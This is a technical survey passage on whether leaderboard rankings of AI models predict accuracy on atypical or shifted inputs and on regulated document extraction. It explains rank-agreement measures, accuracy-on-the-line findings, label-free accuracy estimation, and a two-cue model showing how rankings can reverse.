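# Whether general benchmark rankings predict robustness on atypical inputs and on regulated extraction tasks

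## What the question asks and how agreement between rankings is measured

A general benchmark is a public test of broad ability, rather than of performance on one organisation's task. It might consist of a few thousand exam questions or labelled photographs. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. People choosing a model often start from a leaderboard because it is free to read, whereas running their own test costs money. But their own inputs will differ from those in the benchmark. Some will be atypical, meaning rare in the standard test data, such as a page scanned at an angle, an invoice with an unusual layout or a question in odd phrasing. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on such inputs. It matters a good deal when a model must copy exact names, dates and amounts out of documents, because an auditor may later check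 the results, including those from crooked scans.

### Level, order and threshold

The claim that a leaderboard predicts performance on unusual inputs may mean any of three things. The level claim is that a model with a high general score will also score high on unusual inputs. The order claim is that the better-ranked of two models will also do better on unusual inputs. The threshold claim is that the top-ranked model will do well enough on unusual inputs for a particular use.

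Suppose three models score 96%, 93% and 90% on a general test, and 78%, 71% and 65% on skewed scans, and a buyer needs 95%. The order claim holds because the ranking is the same on both tests. The level claim fails because even the best model loses 18 points on the scans. The threshold claim also fails because no model reaches 95% on them, so a buyer who relies on the ranking would choose the best of the three but still couldn't use it.

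The threshold claim can also hold where the order claim fails. If two models read 99.4% and 99.6% of skewed scans correctly and the use requires 99%, both pass, and the buyer need not care which one leads. The level claim would settle both the order and threshold claims only if it held exactly. If every model kept its exact general score, the order would carry over and the buyer could check the pass mark against the leaderboard. If scores shift by a few points, models that are one point apart can swap ranks.

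In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and ask what further assumptions each conclusion from its scores requires. A test score can be used to estimate the expected score on fresh examples of the same kind if the model is independent of the test data and the test examples are a large random sample from one source. Applying an error rate or a rank to other benchmarks requires evidence that it stays stable across related problems and data. Using the score to make a decision also requires a decision rule that reflects the value of the outcomes, treats subgroups fairly and does no wider harm. A leaderboard does not show how much a wrong loan amount would cost a particular lender, so the threshold claim always needs information from outside the ranking.

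### How documents in use differ from documents in the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes this as p_train ≠ p_test, where p_train is the training distribution and p_test is the test distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates two scores. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out examples from the training source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on examples that come from a different source or have been altered. The buyer of a commercial model seldom knows what was in its training data, so in practice the comparison is between the benchmark's examples, which count as in-distribution, and the buyer's own documents.

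The simplest kind of shift is a new source. For example, a model trained on patients from a few hospitals is used in others, or an extraction system that handles statements from twenty banks receives one from another bank. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalization in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shifts. In their notation, each source d has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture of these distributions with weights q_d, where a new source has weight zero.

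The weights of the subgroups can also change without a new subgroup appearing. For example, a lender whose files are 5% handwritten might take over a rival whose files are 30% handwritten, which raises its share of handwritten files. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift and typically judge a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy changes with the mix of groups and can be high even when the model fails completely on one of them.

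Corruption changes the input but not the correct answer. If researchers add noise to a photograph of a page or rotate it, the loan amount on it is still $240,000. Corruption is therefore convenient to study, because researchers can reuse the original answer key. However, real faxes and phone photographs differ from simulated ones. Koh and colleagues built their collection from naturally occurring shifts because synthetic shifts may be a poor guide to natural ones.

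A change in the link between a cue and the answer is harder to notice, because every input may look ordinary. A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other data. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) gives the example of coloured shapes: if colour and shape go together in training, a model may learn colour, and then do badly at naming shapes when the two no longer go together. Similarly, on invoices from one group of suppliers, the total may always be the last amount on the page. A model that has learned to take the last amount gets all of these right, but returns the deposit when another supplier prints the deposit at the bottom.

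The boundaries between these kinds of shift are partly a matter of convenience. *Change is Hard* (2023) classifies spurious correlation as a subpopulation shift, which makes sense if "total at the bottom" and "deposit at the bottom" are treated as two subgroups whose shares have changed. One fax from a new supplier may involve several kinds at once. The kind of shift still matters for the order claim. If blur lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. But a spurious cue can reverse the ranking, because the models that rely on it most gain from it on the standard test and lose from it elsewhere.

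### Structured and regulated extraction

Document parsing turns a page image or PDF into text, tables and reading order. Structured extraction fills a fixed list of fields, the schema, with values found in a document. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company LlamaIndex, defines extraction as a task in which the user supplies a document and a schema that gives each field a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. The system returns a value for every field, or null if the document doesn't contain one. In this definition, the system also returns the page and position of each value so that a person can check it against the source.

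What counts as a correct value depends on the field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of the same name from the company Contextual AI, illustrates this with a credit agreement. The agreement's identifier must match exactly, the principal amount may differ by rounding, and "ABC Corp" is accepted for "ABC Corporation". The paper also distinguishes omission, where the system misses a value that the document contains, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that the document does not contain. Hallucinations are harder for a reviewer to spot, because an invented date looks like any other date, while an omission leaves a visible blank. A score can count individual correct fields or only documents with every field correct, and the two scores can differ widely.

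Regulated extraction is structured extraction whose output feeds a process in which law, supervision or audit requires accurate records. For example, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many mortgage lenders in the United States to report a register of loan applications. Each entry has fields such as the loan amount and the applicant's income. The values come from the loan file, which may contain an application form, pay slips and faxed letters. A lender might buy software to fill in the register from these files.

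An examiner can then check the software's work field by field. The *HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines* (FFIEC, 2017), from the joint council of US financial supervisors, set out the procedure for data collected from 2018 on. Examiners draw a random sample of register entries, ask the lender for the matching loan files and compare the two. A difference that the lender cannot adequately explain is an error. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance bureau, the lender has to correct and resubmit the data if the errors in the sample exceed certain thresholds, although the guidelines allow tolerances in counting errors. This is a threshold test in the sense used above, and whether the lender chose the top-ranked model is not one of its criteria.

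### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Checking the level or threshold claim requires only the accuracy on the unusual inputs. Checking the order claim requires a measure of how closely two tests' rankings of the same models agree, and three such measures are common.

Pearson's correlation r works on the scores themselves. With xᵢ for model i's score on one test, yᵢ for its score on the other, and x̄ and ȳ for the means,

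r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

The correlation r equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. It doesn't depend on the line's height, so r can be 1 even if every model loses 30 points. Accuracy on the line is the finding that, across many models, OOD accuracy rises in a straight line with ID accuracy after rescaling. Studies of it usually report r².

Spearman's rho (ρ) is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks in place of scores. If there are n models, no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, then

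ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau (τ) works on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both tests and discordant if the lead changes hands. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where the denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 when one order is the other upside down.

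An advantage of tau is that it converts into the reversal rate, which a buyer can picture as the share of model pairs whose order differs between the two rankings. Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C equals the number of pairs minus D, and τ is 1 minus twice the reversal rate. The reversal rate is therefore (1 − τ)/2. *Signal and Noise* (2025) applies the same algebra to the share of pairs that agree.

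Eight models form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. If τ = 0.64, the reversal rate is 0.18, so about 5 pairs (0.18 × 28) reverse their order between the two rankings and 23 keep it, which matches (23 − 5)/28 ≈ 0.64. A buyer who picks two of the eight models at random and uses the leaderboard to judge which is better will be wrong a little more than one time in six.

Pearson's correlation can be close to 1 even when two tests rank the best models in opposite orders. Suppose four models score 40, 90, 91 and 92 on a general test, and 20, 72, 71 and 70 on atypical inputs. Then r = 0.998, nearly all of it because the weak model scores far below the others on both tests. Kendall's τ is 0, because the three pairs that include the weak model keep their order and the three pairs of strong models reverse theirs. Anyone choosing among the top models on a leaderboard should therefore want to know how wide a range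 of models a reported correlation covers.

Tau is also limited, because it does not depend on where in the ranking the reversals fall. The table shows two ways eight models, ranked A to H on a general test, might rank on atypical inputs.

| Order on atypical inputs | Reversed pairs | τ | ρ | New place of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B C D E F A G H | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 6th |
| A B C D H G E F | 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1st |

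Tau is the same in both rows of the table, but a buyer who always takes the leader gets the sixth-best model in the upper row and the best in the lower. Spearman's rho separates the two cases here because it squares the differences in rank, which gives A's fall of five places a lot of weight. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026), a study of document-parsing leaderboards, adds top-k churn, which measures change at the top of the list as the share of the k best models under one ranking that drop out of the k best under the other. For k = 1, the churn is 1 in the upper row and 0 in the lower.

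Leaderboards often round their scores, which can produce ties. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so the simple conversion from tau to reversal rate no longer holds. Chance matters more than ties, because a score of 97% on 200 documents has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a rival at 96% may well come out ahead on the next 200. Some reversals between two rankings would therefore appear even if both tests drew on the same source.

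### Two systems with nearly the same average

An average score can hide poor performance on atypical inputs even when the test includes them. Suppose 5% of an organisation's documents are atypical. System A gets 98% of typical documents and 70% of atypical ones right; system B gets 97% and 90%. A's average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6%, and B's is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 90 = 96.65%. On 10,000 documents, the errors would be as follows:

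| System | Errors on 9,500 typical documents | Errors on 500 atypical documents | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| B | 285 | 50 | 335 |

The total error counts of A and B differ by five in ten thousand documents, but A makes three times as many errors as B on the 500 atypical ones. If those 500 are, for example, handwritten applications from older customers, the choice between A and B matters a great deal to those customers, and the average error rate does not show this.

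Which system has the higher average depends on the mix of typical and atypical documents. If p is the atypical share, A's average is 98 − 28p and B's is 97 − 7p, so the two are equal at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. B ranks first on any benchmark with a larger atypical share than that, and A ranks first below it. At 20% atypical, A averages 92.4% and B averages 95.6%.

A test of ordinary size would also be too small to distinguish the two averages at the original mix. If the systems err independently, a gap of 0.05 points would reach two standard errors only with roughly a million documents. By the same standard, about thirty atypical documents are enough to separate 70% from 90%. If the organisation sets its pass mark at 95%, both systems pass on the average over all documents but fail on the atypical ones.

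## Image classifiers compared on standard and shifted test sets

The best evidence for the order claim comes from image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. Many classifiers are free to download and take little computing power to run, so researchers can run hundreds of them on the same two tests and compare the rankings. The standard tests are usually ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in 10 categories.

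### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so the top models might have led only because their designers had fitted them to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by rebuilding both test sets with new pictures from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

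Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place kept their places. The leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model took first. Those two had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. The margin of error was about one point, so their change in order may be due to chance.

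Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images came with 1.11 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 images, so the better models lost less accuracy on the new images. Overfitting to the old test images therefore doesn't explain the drop well, because the later, more heavily tuned models should then have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were just slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had shown candidate pictures to paid workers and recorded the share who picked each one as an example of its category. They then assembled three versions of the new test set, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the version made of the most often picked images, and 11.8 points lower for the version that matched the original's shares. The choice of images therefore moved average accuracy by about 14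 points, roughly the whole spread among the convolutional networks (then the dominant type of image model) that came after AlexNet, which popularized them in 2012. On all three versions, the models' new accuracy plotted against their original accuracy stayed close to a straight line. The original scores therefore predicted the models' order well, except for near-ties, but were a poor guide to their accuracy on the new images.

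### Skill, difficulty and the probit scale

Recht and colleagues also sketch why the order might survive. Suppose every image has a difficulty t, every model has a skill s, and a model gets an image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's expected accuracy is

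accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ is called the probit. Applying it to both sides turns accuracy into a linear function of skill. Doing this for an old test set (μ₁, σ₁) and a new one (μ₂, σ₂), and eliminating s, gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Since u is always positive, the model that does better on the old test also does better on the new one. For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a model with skill 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and that of a model with skill 2 falls from 92% to 86%. The better model loses less accuracy, as it did on the rebuilt test sets.

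The probit scale is useful even without this explanation. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages must eventually stop fitting. The probit scale stretches both ends of the range without changing which of two models is ahead. Going from 98% to 99% covers about as much of the scale as going from 50% to 60%.

Recht and colleagues offer the skill model only as an illustration. It assumes that an image is equally hard for models of equal skill. If one model is better at classifying blurred images and another at classifying images taken from odd angles, a blurred image has no single difficulty that applies to both, and the argument that models keep their ranking on the shifted test set fails.

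### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilt test sets are a mild kind of shift. Miller and colleagues asked whether the straight line would survive stronger ones. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on the same training source, varying the type of model, the amount of data, the random seed and the training method.
2. Test each model on held-out images from that source and on images from a shifted source.
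3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, both on the probit scale, and fit a line.

They did this with more than 3,000 trained models. ImageNet-V2 in the table is the test set that Recht and colleagues built.

| Standard test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
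| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of these fits are very tight. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Training a model for longer, using more images from the same source or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it. Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this, because it only set an upper limit on the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, and models could have scattered anywhere within that limit.

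These fits cover models from very weak to very strong, so even with an R² of 0.996, the top models may rank differently on the standard and shifted test sets. Among the wildlife models trained from scratch, in-distribution accuracy accounts for only about half of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The most serious exception in the work of Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. Models classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumour. The standard test uses images from the same hospitals as the training data, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and scan slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the standard test, accuracy on the shifted test ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing,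 to 95%.

Averaging each model over ten separate training runs did not remove the scatter, so random seeds don't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation either. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. A hospital that chose any of the 95% models for its score might have bought an excellent system or a useless one. An organisation whose documents come from a new bank or scanner can't know in advance whether its case is more like ImageNet-V2 or this one.

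A smaller exception hints at the cause. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures.

This fits a simple theory that they worked out for linear classifiers. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. Then

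Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The result requires the random push to be independent of the models, and the clouds to keep their shape. Ordinary noise breaks the second condition if the original clouds are stretched more in some directions than in others. Pretraining can break the first, because the extra data may contain information about the shift.

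### Effective robustness and training data

If most models lie on a line, the interesting ones are those that don't. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a model's effective robustness as its height above the line:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with that standard score.

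In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts shifted accuracies of 66% and 78%, respectively. The first model then has an effective robustness of +9 points and the second −2. But the second model classifies more shifted images correctly, so a buyer who only has shifted images should prefer it. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does anything beyond raising ordinary accuracy, but it is a poor criterion for choosing a product.

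Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Under natural shifts, most methods that promised robustness left models about as accurate as their standard test scores predicted. Models trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly on purpose to cause mistakes) were a partial exception. On a test of neighbouring video frames, they averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, meaning accuracy above that prediction. But this measure can be misleading on its own, because such training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common architecture, by 8.5 points on average on the same frames.

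Robustness to simulated damage also predicted robustness to natural shifts only weakly, if at all, so a document system that handles artificially blurred pages may still fail on real faxes.

Only training on larger and more varied data lifted models above the line on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNet-V2 and similar tests, three of the accurate models with extra data were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points above the line. Another model, trained on the same 300 million images as the third, was 0.23 points below it, so extra data did not always help.

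Miller and colleagues found the same unevenness in models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on a specific task. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, the fine-tuned models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but higher up. On wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with photographs from a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. Models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning also departed from the usual line.

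The linear trend between accuracy on standard and shifted test sets is harder to apply to commercial models, because it comes mostly from models that share a training set. The products on a public leaderboard differ in their training data, which is the factor that most clearly moves models off the trend line.

### A wider sample of shifts

Miller and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on most of the shifts they tested, but those shifts may not be typical. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined many more in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks from nine types of pretrained image model and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

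The points formed a rising line for only some of the dataset pairs. For others they formed a vertical line, because nearly all models had about the same ID accuracy, often close to 100%, while their OOD accuracies differed widely. In a third group, every model did badly on the shifted data, whatever its ID score. The remaining pairs showed no clear pattern. The vertical pattern should worry buyers most, since the scores are just as close together on a leaderboard where every model gets 98% or 99%. Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation that the ID test was merely too easy to identify models that would do better on any harder test, because the models' order on the shifted data looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

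In-distribution (ID) accuracy was nevertheless the best predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy among the measures available from a single dataset. Its average rank correlation with OOD accuracy was about 0.49, which is useful but far weaker than the near-perfect fits on ImageNet-V2. Adding accuracy on artificially corrupted images improved the prediction almost not at all. Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy, although other studies have reported negative correlations. They still advise maximising ID accuracy if nothing else is available.

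A model's accuracy on one shifted dataset often predicted its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on another from the same task better than its in-distribution (ID) accuracy did, and it added information that ID accuracy lacked. Similarly, a test on one bank's crooked scans would probably predict a model's accuracy on another bank's crooked scans better than a test on clean pages would.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

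In all these studies the shifted test uses the same task as the standard one, but a buyer usually wants a model for a different task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) carefully fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Across the whole range, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on these datasets. The table shows the relation among models above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the gain on the practical task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

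| Practical task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Only the camera-trap and protein tasks show a useful gain, and even there the correlations are weak. A flat line could just mean that a task is so easy that every model scores near the maximum. This is probably true of the satellite task, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, so a buyer could choose any of them for that task.

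On an eye disease dataset from a public competition, the model with the better ImageNet score did no better. Fang and colleagues trained two models with extra data, larger images and more augmentation, and scored them on agreement with clinicians. ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while ResNet-152, which is larger and has a better ImageNet score, scored 0.890. The competition's winners scored 0.936 on the same measure, so both models had plenty of room to improve.

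Fang and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict accuracy on the line. They trained their models further for each task, which can even out differences between models, and the categories were new. Miller and colleagues tested models on shifted data without further training and kept the categories the same. Using a general model to extract loan amounts without fine-tuning matches neither design, because it combines a new task, as in Fang and colleagues' study, with no further training, as in Miller and colleagues' study.

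Fang and colleagues found that, for four of the six practical tasks, a model's average score on the other five predicted its rank significantly better than its ImageNet score did. This is similar to what Wenzel and colleagues found with a second shifted dataset, and it suggests that practical tasks have something in common that tests on web photographs don't measure.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones are trained on far more images. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) repeated the comparison with 46 image models, including recent ones such as SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and AIMv2, on nine ecology tasks ranging from identifying plants in herbarium specimens to recognising what animals are doing in drone video. Stevens left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, for both ImageNet and the ecology tasks.

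ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the ecology scores, and Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, ρ fell to 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65). Part of this fall comes from comparing a narrower range of models.

Stevens converts these figures into mis-ranking rates of 22% and 30% by taking half of 1 − ρ. That formula is right for Kendall's τ but not for Spearman's ρ, and here it understates the problem. If the two sets of scores are roughly jointly normal, the correlations correspond to τ of about 0.38 and 0.29, which give reversal rates of about 31% and 36%. Someone using ImageNet to choose between two of the stronger models would then pick the wrong one more than a third of the time.

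Among the best models from each family, however, SigLIP 2 ranked first on both ImageNet, with 88.9%, and the ecology average, with 43.5. The two rankings agreed much less below it. DINOv2 and AIMv2 tied at 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on ecology. BioCLIP 2, a specialist model trained on pictures of living things, matched DINOv2's 41.7 but scored only 80.0% on ImageNet, so a buyer who required at least 85% on ImageNet would have ruled it out.

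Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also lose accuracy on unusual pictures. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on a simpler set of out-of-distribution (OOD) images and 58.9% on a harder set. The precision and recall figures are consistent with a task with two equally common answers, so 58.9% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One model's scores can't show whether a ranking holds, but they do show that a model can score well on ordinary images and poorly on unusual ones.

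### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All of the methods so far need correct answers for the shifted data, but an organisation typically has thousands of its own documents and no correct answers for them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data from the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer.

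"Agreement-on-the-Line" reports that when neural networks' out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is linearly related to their in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the agreement between pairs of networks also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either. To estimate OOD accuracy, one measures the agreement of many pairs of models on standard data and on the unlabelled shifted data, fits a line on the probit scale, and puts each model's known ID accuracy into the line's equation.

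For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has slope 0.972 and intercept −0.274. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 0.842, so its estimated accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is Φ(0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274), or about 70.7%. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309, gives 68.7%. An error of two points is typical for this dataset. With a refined version of the method, the average error was under two points on six of the eight shifts where accuracy lay on a line, and about five points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, where it didn't.

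This simple version of the estimate helps only with the level claim, because whenever the slope is positive, the estimated OOD ranking is the same as the ID ranking. But users can check how well the agreement line fits before trusting either the estimate or the ranking. On Camelyon17, the line's R² was only 0.23, which would have warned them to trust neither.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested lightly fine-tuned copies of the same large pretrained network. Such copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often on shifted data and the method overestimates their accuracy. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values fixed most of this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average estimation error was then about 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% when the copies differed only in the order of their training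 data. Customers who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can't use this fix because they can't reset the model's final layer.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest check of such methods in *ODP-Bench*, applying ten label-free methods to 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset they computed Spearman's ρ between the predicted and true rankings of the models. The agreement method reached 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, but −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays whose shifted test set consists of women who are ill. A negative value means that the models the method ranked higher tended to perform worse. On the wildlife photographs, none of the ten methods reached 0.7, the level Yu and colleagues count as effective.

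The methods did worst on tests made up of a subgroup for which a spurious correlation fails. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. If all the models make that mistake, they agree with one another, and their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset by category, without any strong spurious cue, the methods they tried worked about as well as usual, so small groups are not a problem in themselves. An organisation may suspect a spurious cue in its own documents, for example if the total is nearly always the last amount on the page. It then needs correct answers for at least some of the documents where the cue fails.

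## Theory and experiments on when the correlation breaks or reverses

Image classifiers keep their ranking on some shifted datasets but not on others. Both results can occur with classifiers that have only two cues, and the ranking can also reverse.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a system must decide whether an amount on an invoice is the total (y = 1) or some other amount (y = −1). It uses two cues. The stable cue is the wording beside the amount, which means the same thing for every supplier. The unstable cue is the amount's position: familiar suppliers print the total at the bottom, but a group of new suppliers prints the deposit there. Each cue equals y plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that for the new suppliers the position cue equals −y plus noise. The system computes

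score = wording + a · position

and answers "total" if the score is positive. The weight a is how much it relies on position compared with wording.

For familiar suppliers, the score has mean (1 + a)y and standard deviation √(1 + a²). For new suppliers, the mean is (1 − a)y. Therefore

ID accuracy = Φ( (1 + a) / √(1 + a²) ) and OOD accuracy = Φ( (1 − a) / √(1 + a²) ).

The position cue might also change less drastically. If its mean for new suppliers is c · y, OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + ac)/√(1 + a²)). The cue fully reverses at c = −1, is useless at c = 0, and is half as informative as before at c = 0.5.

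| Weight a on position | ID accuracy | OOD, cue reversed | OOD, cue useless | OOD, cue half as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 81% | 87% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 76% | 86% |
| 2 | 91% | 33% | 67% | 81% |

When the cue reverses, so does the ranking of the systems with weights 0, 0.5 and 1. A developer who tunes the weight on familiar invoices will choose a = 1, which has the highest ID accuracy but does no better than chance on new invoices. The systems with weights 0.5 and 2 tie at 91% on familiar invoices but score 67% and 33% on new ones. This resembles the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues saw.

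The ranking also reverses if position merely becomes useless. But if position is still half as informative as before, the systems with weights 0.5 and 1 still beat the system that ignores it.

Suppose every system has a = 0.5 and they differ only in how clearly they read the invoice, so that both cues have a mean of k instead of 1. On the probit scale, each system's OOD accuracy is (1 − a)/(1 + a), or one third, of its ID accuracy. Systems with k = 0.5, 1 and 2 score 75%, 91% and 99.6% on familiar invoices and 59%, 67% and 81% on new ones. They lie on one rising line, so a leaderboard would rank them correctly even though they all rely on a cue that has reversed. The same is true for any shared value of a below 1.

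A straight line therefore doesn't prove that models ignore spurious cues, because they may all rely on them to the same degree. The models' ranking holds if they differ mainly in how well they read all the cues, and it can reverse if they differ mainly in how much weight they give the unstable cue. Products from different companies, trained on different documents, may well differ in both ways.

### Why a random shift is harmless

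Miller and colleagues' theory for linear classifiers predicts a straight line when two Gaussian clouds change their distance and spread and move in a random direction. The two-cue model is also linear and Gaussian, but it can predict the opposite because the direction of the movement is different.

Suppose a linear classifier has d inputs and a weight vector of length 1. Moving an input a distance L in a random direction typically changes the classifier's score by only about L/√d, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is usually nearly at right angles to the weight vector. With 10,000 dimensions, the change is about 1% of L. Such a move hardly affects any of the models, so their ranking depends on their other differences.

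When the position cue reverses, the class centres move by 2 along an axis that only some systems use. After the weights are rescaled to length 1, the system with a = 1 has a weight of 0.71 on that axis and loses 1.41 on the probit scale, so its accuracy falls from 92% to 50%, while the system with a = 0 has no weight there and loses nothing. Both outcomes are therefore possible in linear theory, and only data can show which kind of shift is common.

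### Inverse correlations in real datasets

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that Wenzel and colleagues saw no inverse correlations partly because of the models they chose.

Teney and colleagues mainly used Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals. They took ten copies of DenseNet-121, a common image network, which the dataset's creators had pretrained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each group to respond to different features.

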